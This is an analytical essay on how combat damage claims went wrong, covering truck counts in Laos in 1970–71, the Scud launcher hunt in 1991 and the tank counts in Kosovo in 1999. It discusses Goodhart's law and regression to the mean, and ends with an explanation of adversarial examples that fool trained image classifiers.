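Fire was also an imperfect sign that a truck had been destroyed. The Seventh Air Force concluded from the test that a sustained fire would destroy a truck, but other Air Force analysts thought that mechanics might still salvage the axles, gearbox or engine from a truck that had burned steadily, even if its cargo was gone. Nalty also reports that the North Vietnamese put cans of fuel in wrecks, which would have defeated the new rule more easily than the old one. However, most attacks in 1970–71 were on moving trucks,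 so wrecks cannot account for most of the claims.

The Seventh Air Force then estimated what the 1970–71 count would have been under the new rule. It published the estimate but left the official totals unchanged.

| Dry season 1970–71 | Original count | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| AC-130s: destroyed | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| AC-130s: damaged | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| All aircraft: destroyed | 16,226 | about 10,700 |
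| All aircraft: damaged | 4,700 | about 8,200 |
| All aircraft: total | 20,926 | about 18,900 |

The new rule cut the number destroyed by a third but the combined total by only a tenth, because most of the trucks no longer counted as destroyed were counted as damaged instead. The combined total of 20,000 became widely known. It looks fairly robust as a count of trucks that aircraft hit, but it is far too high as a count of trucks that North Vietnam lost.

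The old rule also distorted comparisons between aircraft. Crews of the B-57G, a light bomber with incendiary and laser-guided bombs, reported destroying about 2.2 trucks for each sortie that attacked any. For the AC-130 gunship, the figure was 7.7 under the old rule and 3.5 under the new one. The gunship's rate was therefore about 1.6 times the B-57G's, instead of 3.5 times. Cole records that the Air Force meanwhile planned to increase the AC-130 force to 18 aircraft by January 1972. The corrected figures would have made a weaker case for the extra expense.

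### Photographs, tapes and discounts

The Air Force tried to confirm the claims with photographs long before it changed the rule. Between December 1969 and June 1970, crews sent the positions of 4,747 claimed kills to a reconnaissance wing, which obtained good photographs of most of them. Its interpreters confirmed only 171, at most about 7 percent of the claims the photographs covered. The wing's commander accepted that some positions were wrong, that foliage hid some trucks and that the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees, but he thought the interpreters should still have been able to confirm many more.

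His reasoning is sound, but the 7 percent is not an estimate of how many claims were true. A truck that was still running would have driven away before the aircraft with the camera arrived, and soldiers might have removed a destroyed one. In either case, the photograph would show an empty road.

AC-130 crews also tried to videotape their attacks. According to Nalty, interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, partly because fires and exploding shells blinded the cameras. The brightest fires were therefore among the hardest to examine, although they were the best evidence of a destroyed truck.

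Officers who had worked on the campaign disagreed about the count. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who had served in an air control centre, called the figures "impossible to prove". Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, was certain that his crews had destroyed the trucks they claimed, because if a truck did not explode or burn, "it wasn't a kill". His crews may well have followed that standard, but the AC-130 crews, who belonged to a different wing, did not follow it until May 1971.

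Commando Bolt, the technique of bombing coordinates where ground sensors had detected traffic, was even harder to assess. Clouds completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of its strikes on trucks between July 1970 and March 1971, which supports General Slay's doubt that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck. But crews claimed only 338 trucks destroyed, about 2 percent of the season's total, in 2,586 Commando Bolt strikes during the 1970–71 campaign, so removing them all would hardly have changed the count.

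Officials who distrusted the total often just reduced it. In April 1971, Senate subcommittee staff wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, took off about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took off 75 percent. For 1970–71, the smaller discount would leave about 14,600 trucks and the larger about 5,200. The Air & Space Forces Association calls the 75 percent discount arbitrary and notes that the CIA's own information was not always accurate.

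A fixed discount also cannot correct the trend. Claims doubled between 1969–70 and 1970–71, and taking 75 percent off both years does not change that. If a looser rule caused part of the increase, the later year needed a larger discount.

### Checking the count against the number of trucks

One could also test the claims without judging any single attack, by comparing the claimed losses with the number of trucks North Vietnam had. In 1971, an officer from the Tactical Air Command reported that, according to the intelligence figures, North Vietnam should have run out of vehicles. "The trucks continue to roll however," he added, in a message that Cole quotes.

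The check relies on simple bookkeeping:

closing stock = opening stock + imports − losses

If North Vietnam permanently lost 20,000 trucks in a year and imported 6,000, it must have started the year with at least 14,000. Starting with exactly 14,000 would have left it with none, but American reconnaissance aircraft continued to photograph thousands of trucks in North Vietnam, and others were still driving through Laos. If 5,000 remained at the end of the year, North Vietnam must have started with 19,000.

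American estimates were much lower. In 1970 the CIA estimated the whole North Vietnamese fleet at about 6,000 trucks. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said that claims were at times twice the total number of trucks, which would imply a fleet of about 10,000 for 1970–71. If North Vietnam started with 6,000 trucks, imported another 6,000 and had 5,000 left at the end, it could have permanently lost 7,000, or 11,000 if it started with 10,000. The higher estimate is just high enough for the revised count of 10,700 destroyed, but neither is high enough for the original count of 16,226.

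The DIA ran a similar calculation by computer. For 1969 it assumed fewer losses than the 9,012 trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, yet the model's fleet still fell to zero 14 times during the year. The assumed losses must have been too high, or the starting fleet or the number of replacements too low, but the calculation does not show which.

For Laos alone, analysts could use the road sensors to count trucks entering from North Vietnam and subtract those that went back. In 1969–70 the difference was at most 2,100 trucks, while crews claimed nearly 6,300 destroyed. In 1970–71 the difference was about 4,500. Even after analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that were already in Laos, they could account for only 6,000 of the 16,226 claimed.

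The Seventh Air Force replied that the sensors missed much of the traffic because many roads had none. The invasion of 1972 later showed that this was a fair objection. But the Seventh Air Force had relied on the same sensors to claim that less than 12 percent of the supplies entering Laos in 1970–71 reached South Vietnam and Cambodia. If the sensors missed enough trucks to explain the gap in losses, they could also have missed a large volume of supplies.

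The estimate of supplies getting through also depended on the truck count. Analysts took the number of trucks that the last sensors detected on the way out of Laos and subtracted those that crews claimed to have destroyed between there and the border. Every false claim in that area therefore lowered the estimate, which made it less useful for checking whether the count was inflated.

### Repairs and repeated hits

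The stock check covers only permanent losses, and many hits on trucks did not cause one. Suppose aircraft hit the same truck four times in a season, and mechanics repair it after the first three. The crews can truthfully claim four trucks, but the fleet has lost one. If every truck hit had that history, 20,000 claims would correspond to 5,000 lost trucks, and North Vietnam could have enlarged its fleet by importing 6,000.

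The share of claims that end in a permanent loss, p, is the number of permanent losses divided by the number of claims. With 20,000 claims and a steady fleet that needs 6,000 imports to replace its losses, p is 6,000/20,000, or 30 percent. We can't tell from this check what happened in the other 70 percent. The crews may have missed, caused only light damage, or wrecked trucks that mechanics then rebuilt. Salvage lowers p further, because two wrecks can supply the parts for one working truck.

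This could reconcile much of the evidence. Crews could have hit most of the trucks they claimed, as the AC-130's results at Bien Hoa suggest, while North Vietnam lost far fewer. The estimated size of the fleet in Laos fits this view. Nalty reports that analysts at Task Force Alpha, the sensor centre, believed about 3,375 trucks operated there at any one time. The 1970–71 campaign lasted about 200 days, so 16,226 permanent losses would mean about 80 a day, enough to eliminate the fleet in six weeks unless new trucks kept arriving. If crews were often hitting trucks that were later repaired, North Vietnam would have needed far fewer replacements.

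A damaged truck carries no supplies while it is being repaired, and the repair uses up the enemy's spare parts and mechanics' labour. A count of hits could have served as a rough measure of this disruption, but the Air Force reported it as the number of trucks destroyed, and officials compared that number with the size of the fleet.

### What North Vietnam's imports can show

The best defence of the claims comes from Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association. Mark found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this made the claims a reasonable basis for discussion but did not prove them.

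Truck imports equal total losses plus the change in fleet size. Those losses include trucks that wore out, crashed or were bombed in North Vietnam. So unless the fleet was shrinking, imports set an upper limit on the number of trucks lost in Laos, and the real number could be well below it.

If Nalty is right that the large truck orders of 1971 were meant for the coming invasion, imports that year exceeded past losses. The delivery dates support him, but some of the trucks could still have been replacements, because an army planning an offensive would also want to make up its earlier losses.

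For 1970–71 the correspondence looks weak in any case. North Vietnam asked its allies for 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the year beginning in July 1971, and not all of them were for Laos. The request was a record, which suggests heavy losses, but it was only about half of even the revised count of trucks destroyed. The figures could match more closely over several years, because a truck lost in one season might not be replaced until a later one.

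The request is also close to the sensor-based estimate of 6,000 and to the 5,200 left after the CIA and DIA discount. This agreement gives the figures some support, but they may not be independent. All three come from American intelligence, and officials may have chosen a 75 percent discount because it gave a plausible number of losses. The evidence suggests permanent losses of about 5,000 to 11,000 trucks in 1970–71, which would still have been heavy for a fleet of 6,000 to 10,000.

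### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but others have since applied the idea more widely. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways such a regularity can collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

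The regressional variant can occur without dishonesty. Every measure contains some error, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick the cases where error raised the score the most. A squadron with a record month was probably both good and lucky, and its next month is likely to be worse.

In the extremal variant, a measure that works under ordinary conditions fails when optimisation pushes it into unfamiliar ones. A direct hit from a 500-pound bomb is a good sign that a truck is destroyed, and a much better one than a direct hit from a 40-millimetre shell. As the Air Force concentrated on the aircraft that scored the most hits, gunship shells came to account for most of the trucks counted as destroyed, and a hit became a less reliable sign that a truck had been destroyed.

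The causal variant occurs when someone raises a measure without affecting what it used to indicate. The number of trucks destroyed would normally indicate how much of the supplies was lost. But North Vietnam's allies supplied new trucks and its forces in the South needed little cargo, so destroying more trucks might barely have affected the fighting, even if the count was perfectly accurate.

Finally, in the adversarial variant, people with their own aims manipulate the measure. The North Vietnamese did this by placing fuel cans in wrecked trucks, since a crew that mistook the fire for another destroyed truck would stop firing and might leave other trucks alone. People on the side that owns the measure can also manipulate it if they gain from a high score.

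### How much of a high score is real

The regressional effect has an exact form when the errors are simple enough. Let V be a crew's true result, measured as its difference from the average, and let E be an independent error. The reported score is M = V + E. Suppose that V and E both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. For a crew whose score is m, the expected true result is

expected V, given M = m: m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

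where var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread around its mean.

To derive this, we choose a number c that makes the remainder V − cM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of V and M must then equal c times the variance of M. Because E is independent of V, that covariance is var(V) and the variance of M is var(V) + var(E), so c = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). Uncorrelated normal variables are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. The expected value of V at a score of m is therefore cm.

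If the true results have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 3, then c = 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. If a crew scores 8 trucks above the average, its true result is probably about 2 above average, and the other 6 are error. Singling out a crew for its high score is enough to produce this error, even if the crew did not exaggerate.

This applies to the best nights and the best crews. On 14 January 1971 one AC-130 crew claimed 58 trucks destroyed and 7 damaged, a squadron record. AC-130 crews that month claimed an average of about 6 trucks destroyed or damaged per mission. If the variances were again 1 and 3 and the average were correct, the expected true figure for the record night would be about 6 + (65 − 6)/4, or 21. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody measured the variances, and truck counts, which cannot fall below zero, do not follow a normal distribution. Cole also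 attributes the record to ideal conditions, an experienced crew and sensors that all worked, so more of it may have been real than the formula implies. A planner would still have been wrong to expect 65 trucks from the next crew.

The formula does not apply to the season's total. Errors with a mean of zero raise some reports and lower others, and over thousands of reports they nearly cancel out. If crews had made only such errors, the best missions would have looked better than they were, but the total of 20,926 would have been about right. An inflated total requires errors that raise the counts on average.

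The gunship rule produced such errors because it counted many repairable trucks as destroyed and few or no destroyed trucks as repairable. Suppose crews destroy an average of 4 trucks a mission and the rule adds an average of 4 more to each report. The average score is then 8. With the variances above, a crew that scores 16 has an expected true result of 4 + (16 − 8)/4, or 6. An analyst who knows about random error but not about the rule will calculate 8 + (16 − 8)/4, or 10. More reports would make the analyst's figure more precise but no more accurate. Finding the added 4 requires evidence from outside the reports, such as an inspection of the trucks at Bien Hoa.

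Apart from any flaw in the counting rule, a person who wants a high score can adjust a report whenever the rule leaves room for judgement. The errors then depend on who is reporting and how much pressure they are under, so they are no longer independent and no longer average to zero. One special operations commander, quoted by Nalty, thought that forward air controllers, the spotter pilots who directed strikes and reported on them, were "telling commanders what they want to hear".

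That is one officer's opinion about the spotter pilots, not the gunship crews who made most of the claims. The April conference cleared the gunship crews of misreporting, but those present included some of the crews and commanders whose campaign looked better with a high count. The change of rule is stronger evidence in the crews' favour, because it removed more than half of the AC-130s' destroyed trucks from the count without assuming that any crew had lied. Motive may have mattered more among their superiors, who let an unauthorised rule stand for about six months while the count broke records. Or they may not have noticed the rule until the total became impossible to believe.

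## Decoys and disputed results in Iraq and Kosovo, 1991 to 2000

The Americans could rarely inspect what they had bombed in Laos. After the wars in Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, investigators could inspect at least some of the bombed areas and compare what they found with aircrews' reports. Aircraft also carried far more accurate weapons by then. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official study directed by Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University, compared their accuracy with that of Second World War bombing. In the Second World War, an 80 percent chance of destroying one factory building of 50 by 100 feet would have taken more than 530 B-17 bombers and 3,100 bombs. In 1991, pilots of the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their aim points with about 80 percent of their laser-guided bombs when the weather allowed them to find the target.

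That accuracy was useful only if there was a real target at the aim point, which in both wars was much harder to ensure.

### The hunt for mobile Scud launchers

Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, which were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, during the 43-day war in 1991. Most fell on Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to Kipphut's *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (2003), Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, hoped the attacks on Israel would break up the American-led coalition. Patriot missile batteries tried to shoot the Scuds down, while aircraft searched for the launchers.

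Coalition planners had hoped to prevent most launches by bombing Iraq's fixed launch sites in the first hours. But by the end of August 1990 Iraq had begun to disperse its mobile launchers, large trucks that each carried and fired one missile, and it never used the fixed sites. The survey describes those sites, though genuine, as having functioned as decoys on the first night.

The planners also expected mobile launchers to stand in the open for some time before firing, as they had in Soviet exercises and in Iraq's war with Iran. Instead, Iraqi crews cut their preparations short, mostly avoided radio and radar emissions, and fired more than 80 percent of their missiles at night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing. A pilot who arrived ten minutes after a launch might have to search a circle of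 78 square miles (π × 5²). Arriving after five minutes would reduce this to about 20 square miles, because the search area grows with the square of the delay.

Even 20 square miles was far too much to search. F-15E strike aircraft crews generally could not find a launcher even when told which square mile a Scud had just been launched from. Orbiting crews saw 42 launches but could seldom pick out the launcher well enough to attack it.

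The US Air Force had good reason to expect this. In late 1990, in a project called Touted Gleem, it sent three types of strike aircraft to look for a real Scud launcher at night. The crews had precise coordinates, yet they found the launcher "virtually impossible to find", especially when its missile was lying flat. The search would be harder in Iraq, where crews would not have the coordinates.

### Eighty claims and no confirmed launcher

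Aircrews nevertheless reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, including 51 claimed by A-10 attack aircraft crews, and American special forces claimed another nine to eleven. After the war, the survey could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most of the attacks probably destroyed something, but that most of the objects were decoys, vehicles such as tanker trucks, or other things that looked like launchers to a radar or heat sensor.

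Comparing the claims with Iraq's stock of launchers, as was done for trucks in Laos, also rules out most of them. The survey estimated that Iraq might have started with between the high twenties and the mid-thirties of mobile launchers, and at least 19 survived, so Iraq could have lost about 16 at most. Air attacks did not necessarily destroy even those. Time reported that Iraq had told the United Nations (UN) that it scrapped its remaining launchers itself. American commanders had been more careful in public than the crews' total suggests, announcing only 16 mobile launchers destroyed during the war.

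UN observers who later oversaw the destruction of Iraq's launchers and decoys said that, even on the ground, they could not tell the best decoys from real launchers beyond 25 yards. Iraq also placed ordinary vehicles in the launch areas. This makes it hard to separate deception from error, because a burning tanker truck might have been a decoy or belonged to a driver with no part in the war.

Attack conditions gave crews little chance to discover a mistake. A squadron history declassified by the US Department of Defense (1996) records that night crews sometimes simply bombed coordinates, and could not be certain of a kill unless they saw secondary explosions. Even these were an unreliable sign, because a fuel truck can also explode.

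Israeli critics thought the crews could have done better with bolder tactics. Aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas rather than over them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought a veteran F-15E crew had a "pretty good chance" if it knew the launcher's position to within a kilometre or two. But the survey judged the sensor limits insurmountable. Touted Gleem supports that view, since its crews failed with better information than the board assumed.

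Damage assessments could be misleading even when bombs hit genuine targets. When the war ended, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that five of the eight Iraqi nuclear sites on its list were destroyed, two damaged and one still working. By October 1991, UN inspectors had found 21 nuclear facilities. Iraq had also moved nuclear fuel and critical machinery out of known buildings, sometimes into nearby fields, and as a result many accurate bombs hit largely empty buildings. The assessment may have been right about every building on the list, but it greatly overstated the damage to the programme. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, an evaluation by the US Congress's auditors, also found that damage to several major groups of targets was more limited than the Pentagon had reported to Congress.

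### Dummy tanks and guns in Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from attacking and expelling the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo. The campaign lasted 78 days. NATO sent no ground troops into combat, so Yugoslav units could spread out and hide their armour in woods and villages without risking defeat by an opposing army. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time, and most pilots flew above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire.

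The Yugoslav army also used decoys. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls seeing more of them as the war went on. He flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10, both attacking targets and choosing them for other aircraft. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, published as Yugoslav forces withdrew in June 1999, described fake guns and painted roads. NATO's investigators later found that nine reported strikes on tanks or self-propelled guns had hit decoys.

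Popular accounts of the war also describe dummy bridges, and stoves or other heaters placed beside dummy vehicles to attract heat sensors, but these are much less well documented. The heaters are plausible, because the infrared equipment on F-16s could not identify targets at night, according to Haun, and a heated dummy might pass for a real vehicle on a sensor that shows only a warm shape.

Pilots who bombed decoys had not always been fooled. Haun says that crews often made little effort to tell decoys from real vehicles and attacked whatever they found. If the object disappeared, it had probably been a decoy. This made sense while bombs were plentiful and targets scarce, because wasting a bomb was better than letting a real tank escape. The number of decoys hit is therefore a poor measure of how often pilots were deceived.

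### Four counts of the losses

US Defence Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the first totals on 10 June 1999. Six days later General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, gave much lower figures. NATO published a revised assessment in September. In May 2000 John Barry and Evan Thomas reported the results of a ground survey in Newsweek, under the headline "The Kosovo Cover-Up".

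| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
| Pavkovic, June 1999 | 13 (tanks only) | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Ground survey, as reported by Newsweek | 14 (tanks only) | 18 | 20 |

The June figures came from a tally that military staffs kept during the bombing. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, notes that the briefing slide did not specify whether the vehicles had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. But Cohen told reporters that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery and over a third of the armoured vehicles.

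For the September assessment, a team under Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force reviewed 1,955 reports from pilots. It accepted a strike as successful only if another source, such as cockpit video, a later photograph, a forward air controller's statement or evidence found on the ground, supported the pilot's report. The team accepted 1,102 strikes, or 56 percent, including 25 on decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). To avoid counting a vehicle twice, it treated reported hits within two nautical miles of each other as repeated strikes on the same vehicle.

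That procedure was much stricter than the one the Seventh Air Force had used for trucks in Laos. But a strike counted as "successful" if a weapon hit what appeared to be a valid target, whether or not the target could be repaired.

For the ground survey, NATO's investigators looked for wrecks at 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. Newsweek counted only what the investigators could verify as destroyed. According to The Independent, the survey report recorded 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had "confirmed". That is about 8 percent, close to the share of truck claims that photo interpreters confirmed in Laos. Both figures may be too low, because someone may have removed destroyed vehicles before they could be counted.

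For tanks, the two counts are closer than they look. The Independent published NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns in September 1999:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck confirmed on site | 26 |
| Supported by several sources, but no wreck | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO's figure of 93 is the sum of the first two rows. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek's 14 tanks were therefore among the wrecks NATO had reported eight months before Newsweek alleged a cover-up. Many reports set 14 beside 93, which compares destroyed tanks with all reported hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. The disagreement is over the 67 reported hits that left no wreck.

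### What happened to the other 67

NATO replied that the Yugoslav army had taken its damaged vehicles away. Rebecca Grant, an analyst who had advised the Air Force on the campaign, defends this explanation in *True Blue*. Armies normally recover damaged equipment, and Grant says the Yugoslavs had about a hundred heavy transporters and until 20 June to leave, while the survey team did not start work until early July. All 26 wrecks were beyond repair, as one would expect if the army had taken everything worth saving.

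Haun has some direct evidence for this. In 2010 he visited six places he had attacked, and at one of them villagers confirmed that his missile had burned out a self-propelled gun. They said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other vehicles damaged nearby. Haun also found that the Serbs had abandoned only the vehicles and guns he had hit in the last few days of the war. But six sites are a small sample, and unexploded bombs kept him close to main roads, so he could not check the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

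Nardulli and colleagues doubted that removal could explain much of the gap. They wrote that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, contrary to Grant's account, and would have had to use them under threat of air attack. The survey team found no drag marks, and no destroyed equipment around Mount Pastrik, where B-52s had attacked Yugoslav troops fighting Albanian guerrillas. The units that left Kosovo seemed in good order and had plenty of undamaged equipment, though nobody counted it at the border.

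Nardulli and colleagues also compared the weapons Yugoslavia declared under a regional arms-control agreement at the start of 1999 and of 2000. The 2000 declaration listed nine fewer tanks, 20 fewer armoured carriers and 15 fewer guns and mortars. These differences probably understate the losses. Pavkovic had admitted losing 13 tanks, and the declared number of self-propelled howitzers fell by only one, although the survey team had found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia may have replaced some weapons, left some types out of the declaration or reported false numbers.

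Both sides had an interest in the result. Grant acknowledged that the tank count was part of a long dispute over whether aircraft could defeat an army without ground troops, and the RAND study was written for the US Army. The 67 were most likely a mixture. Some were probably real vehicles that aircraft had damaged, since a tank that loses a track can be running again within days, while others may have been near misses or unrecognised decoys. Haun describes all 67 as severely damaged, but NATO's rule covered only whether a weapon had hit, not how much damage it had done.

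Without the 19 duplicates, there are 162 reported strikes. The pilots would have been right 16 percent of the time if only the 26 wrecks had been real targets, and 94 percent of the time if every report had been right except those of the nine known decoys.

### Accurate hits on the wrong object

A guided bomb hits a decoy as accurately as it hits a tank. Suppose that crews attack 40 tanks and 60 decoys and cannot tell them apart. With weapons that hit one time in ten, they destroy 4 tanks and 6 decoys. With weapons that hit eight times in ten, they destroy 32 tanks and 48 decoys. The more accurate weapons are well worth having, but they increase the number of decoys hit by the same factor as the number of tanks.

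If the crews report every hit as a tank, their count rises from 10 to 80, and both figures are two and a half times too high. In general, if a share q of the objects is real and weapons hit with probability h, then N attacks produce hN recorded kills and qhN real ones. The count is too high by a factor of 1/q. Because h cancels out, more accurate weapons do not reduce the exaggeration.

Guided weapons can also make false kills look better documented. Cockpit video may show a bomb striking the centre of a tank-shaped object, and under NATO's rule the video could serve as the second source. It would be good evidence that the bomb had hit but much weaker evidence of what the object was, because the camera and the pilot, like two sensors of one type, had viewed it from the same height.

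The team removed the decoys it recognised, but good decoys are hard to recognise and light ones may leave little behind. The 25 decoys among the accepted strikes are therefore a minimum.

Mistakes also occurred without any decoy, when genuine clues were out of date. On 12 May 1999 Haun saw a long metal barn beside freshly dug earth banks of the kind Serbian tanks used for cover. Muddy tracks led from the banks to the barn, intelligence reports had placed tanks in the village, and drone surveillance the day before had shown the Serbs hiding vehicles in a similar building. Haun and two Turkish F-16s bombed the barn, and it burned. He believed he had destroyed armour until he visited in 2010, when the family there told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep.

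### Suppression as a measure of success

Air commanders in both wars argued that an attack could succeed without destroying its target. A launcher that stays hidden fires no missiles, and a tank under a haystack takes no part in the fighting. Counting wrecks would miss this effect. Haun points out that the count could even mislead, because the more an army fears air attack, the fewer vehicles it will expose.

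There is some evidence that the Scud hunt suppressed launches in Iraq. The Iraqis fired 33 Scuds in the first seven days of the war, almost five a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, about 1.5 a day. An Air Force history released by the US Department of Defense (1996) attributes the decline to the intensity of the hunt. The US Air Force survey concludes only that the launches were "somewhat" suppressed. It also notes that Iraq's weekly average was about 35 percent lower than in 1988, when Iraq fired missiles at Iranian cities without facing a concerted air attack.

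Launch counts are a much better measure than claimed kills because they do not depend on what the hunting crews thought they had hit. But they are not enough to establish why the rate fell. Iraq may have fired its prepared missiles in the first week and then saved the rest, and its aims in 1988 were different. Fewer launches also did not necessarily mean less harm. The deadliest Scud attack came near the end of the war, on 25 February, when a missile hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people.

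Suppressing the Scud launches also took a large effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, about 28 for every missile Iraq fired. The survey counts about 1,460 strikes, because it leaves out support flights and patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else. Only about 215 of those strikes were reported as attacks on mobile launchers. Kipphut compares the hunt with the Allied campaign against German V-1 and V-2 missiles in the Second World War, which took nearly 69,000 sorties. Bombing delayed the first V-weapon attacks by three to six months, but the Germans still launched an average of more than 80 a day in the summer of 1944. Kipphut judges the results of both campaigns inconclusive at best.

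In Kosovo, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, said that the bombing had kept the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". The claim that they were hidden is well supported, since pilots rarely saw armour in the open. But the bombing suppressed the use of tanks far more than the violence NATO had set out to stop, because the Serbian forces could drive out civilians without tanks. Haun watched these forces travel from village to village in civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack. The expulsions continued on a large scale through April, and Nardulli and colleagues report that the number of Yugoslav ground troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing.

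Other defenders of the campaign pointed to the final result. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, told Parliament in October 1999 that the outcome was the measure of success (Hansard, 1999). Stephen Aubin, a critic of the Newsweek article, argued in an exchange of letters with Barry that the number of tanks was irrelevant because the combined effects of military and other actions had brought victory. Barry called this "rubbish" and wrote that if aircraft were bad at finding scattered vehicles in difficult country, the Air Force should admit it and either improve or avoid such battles.

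Barry's point holds even though NATO won. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms in June 1999. By then Russia had joined in presenting them, and bombing was damaging Yugoslavia's power supply and industry. Haun, who had spent the war attacking the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, concluded that those attacks had not persuaded Milosevic to withdraw his troops.

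## Trained image classifiers and inputs made to fool them, 2013 to 2026

Pilots over Kosovo judged for themselves whether a shape on the ground was a tank. Since then, software trained on labelled images has taken over part of that work. A good dummy can fool the software as it fooled the pilots, but the software also makes mistakes no pilot would make, and an opponent can find some of them by calculation.

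### A rule learned from examples

An engineer writing a rule by hand might define a truck as a warm rectangle five to ten metres long. Anyone who reads that rule can see that it will match a heated box of the right size and miss a truck with a cold engine.

To train a model, engineers collect thousands of images and label each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers the model uses to multiply and combine pixel values. The algorithm scores each answer with a loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and changes the weights to lower the loss. Nothing in this procedure makes the model rely on the features a person would use. If most trucks in the training images are on roads, a stretch of road in a new image may raise the probability the model gives to "truck".

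Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that models for recognising vehicles in such images relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Altering the vehicle's image therefore made little difference to their classifications, which could make the models seem robust.

Owners usually test a model on images they held back from training, but high accuracy on those images is a poor guide to how the model will handle images an opponent has chosen. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a measure of its error. An opponent with a copy of the model can also use this calculation to adjust an image, keeping the weights fixed, until the loss rises.

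### The worst small change

Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J(θ, x, y) the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel small, so a person would still see the same picture. In a related version, the attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

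The problem has an exact solution for a linear model, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it reports a truck whenever the total is above zero. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the total by wᵢδᵢ. To hide a truck, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then lowers the total by ε|wᵢ|, so the whole image lowers it by

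ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights are plus or minus 0.02, and ε is 0.01, the change to each pixel lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together the changes lower it by 2. A truck that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the model misses it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000, or 0.02. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail against a change that looks no stronger but moves the total a hundred times as far.

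Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this argument to deep networks, which pass an image through many layers. They proposed that such networks respond almost linearly to small changes. An attacker can then calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and shift every pixel that way by a fixed amount, ε, in a single step. When handwritten digits were altered this way, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, people could still read them easily, but a network misclassified 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

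The attack works, but the explanation for it is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the output of the networks it tested changes slope more often in the direction of this attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the networks are nearly linear. The linear model shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

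### From altered files to printed patches, 2013 to 2021

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect a year before Goodfellow's paper, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. In one randomly chosen set, the classifier labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

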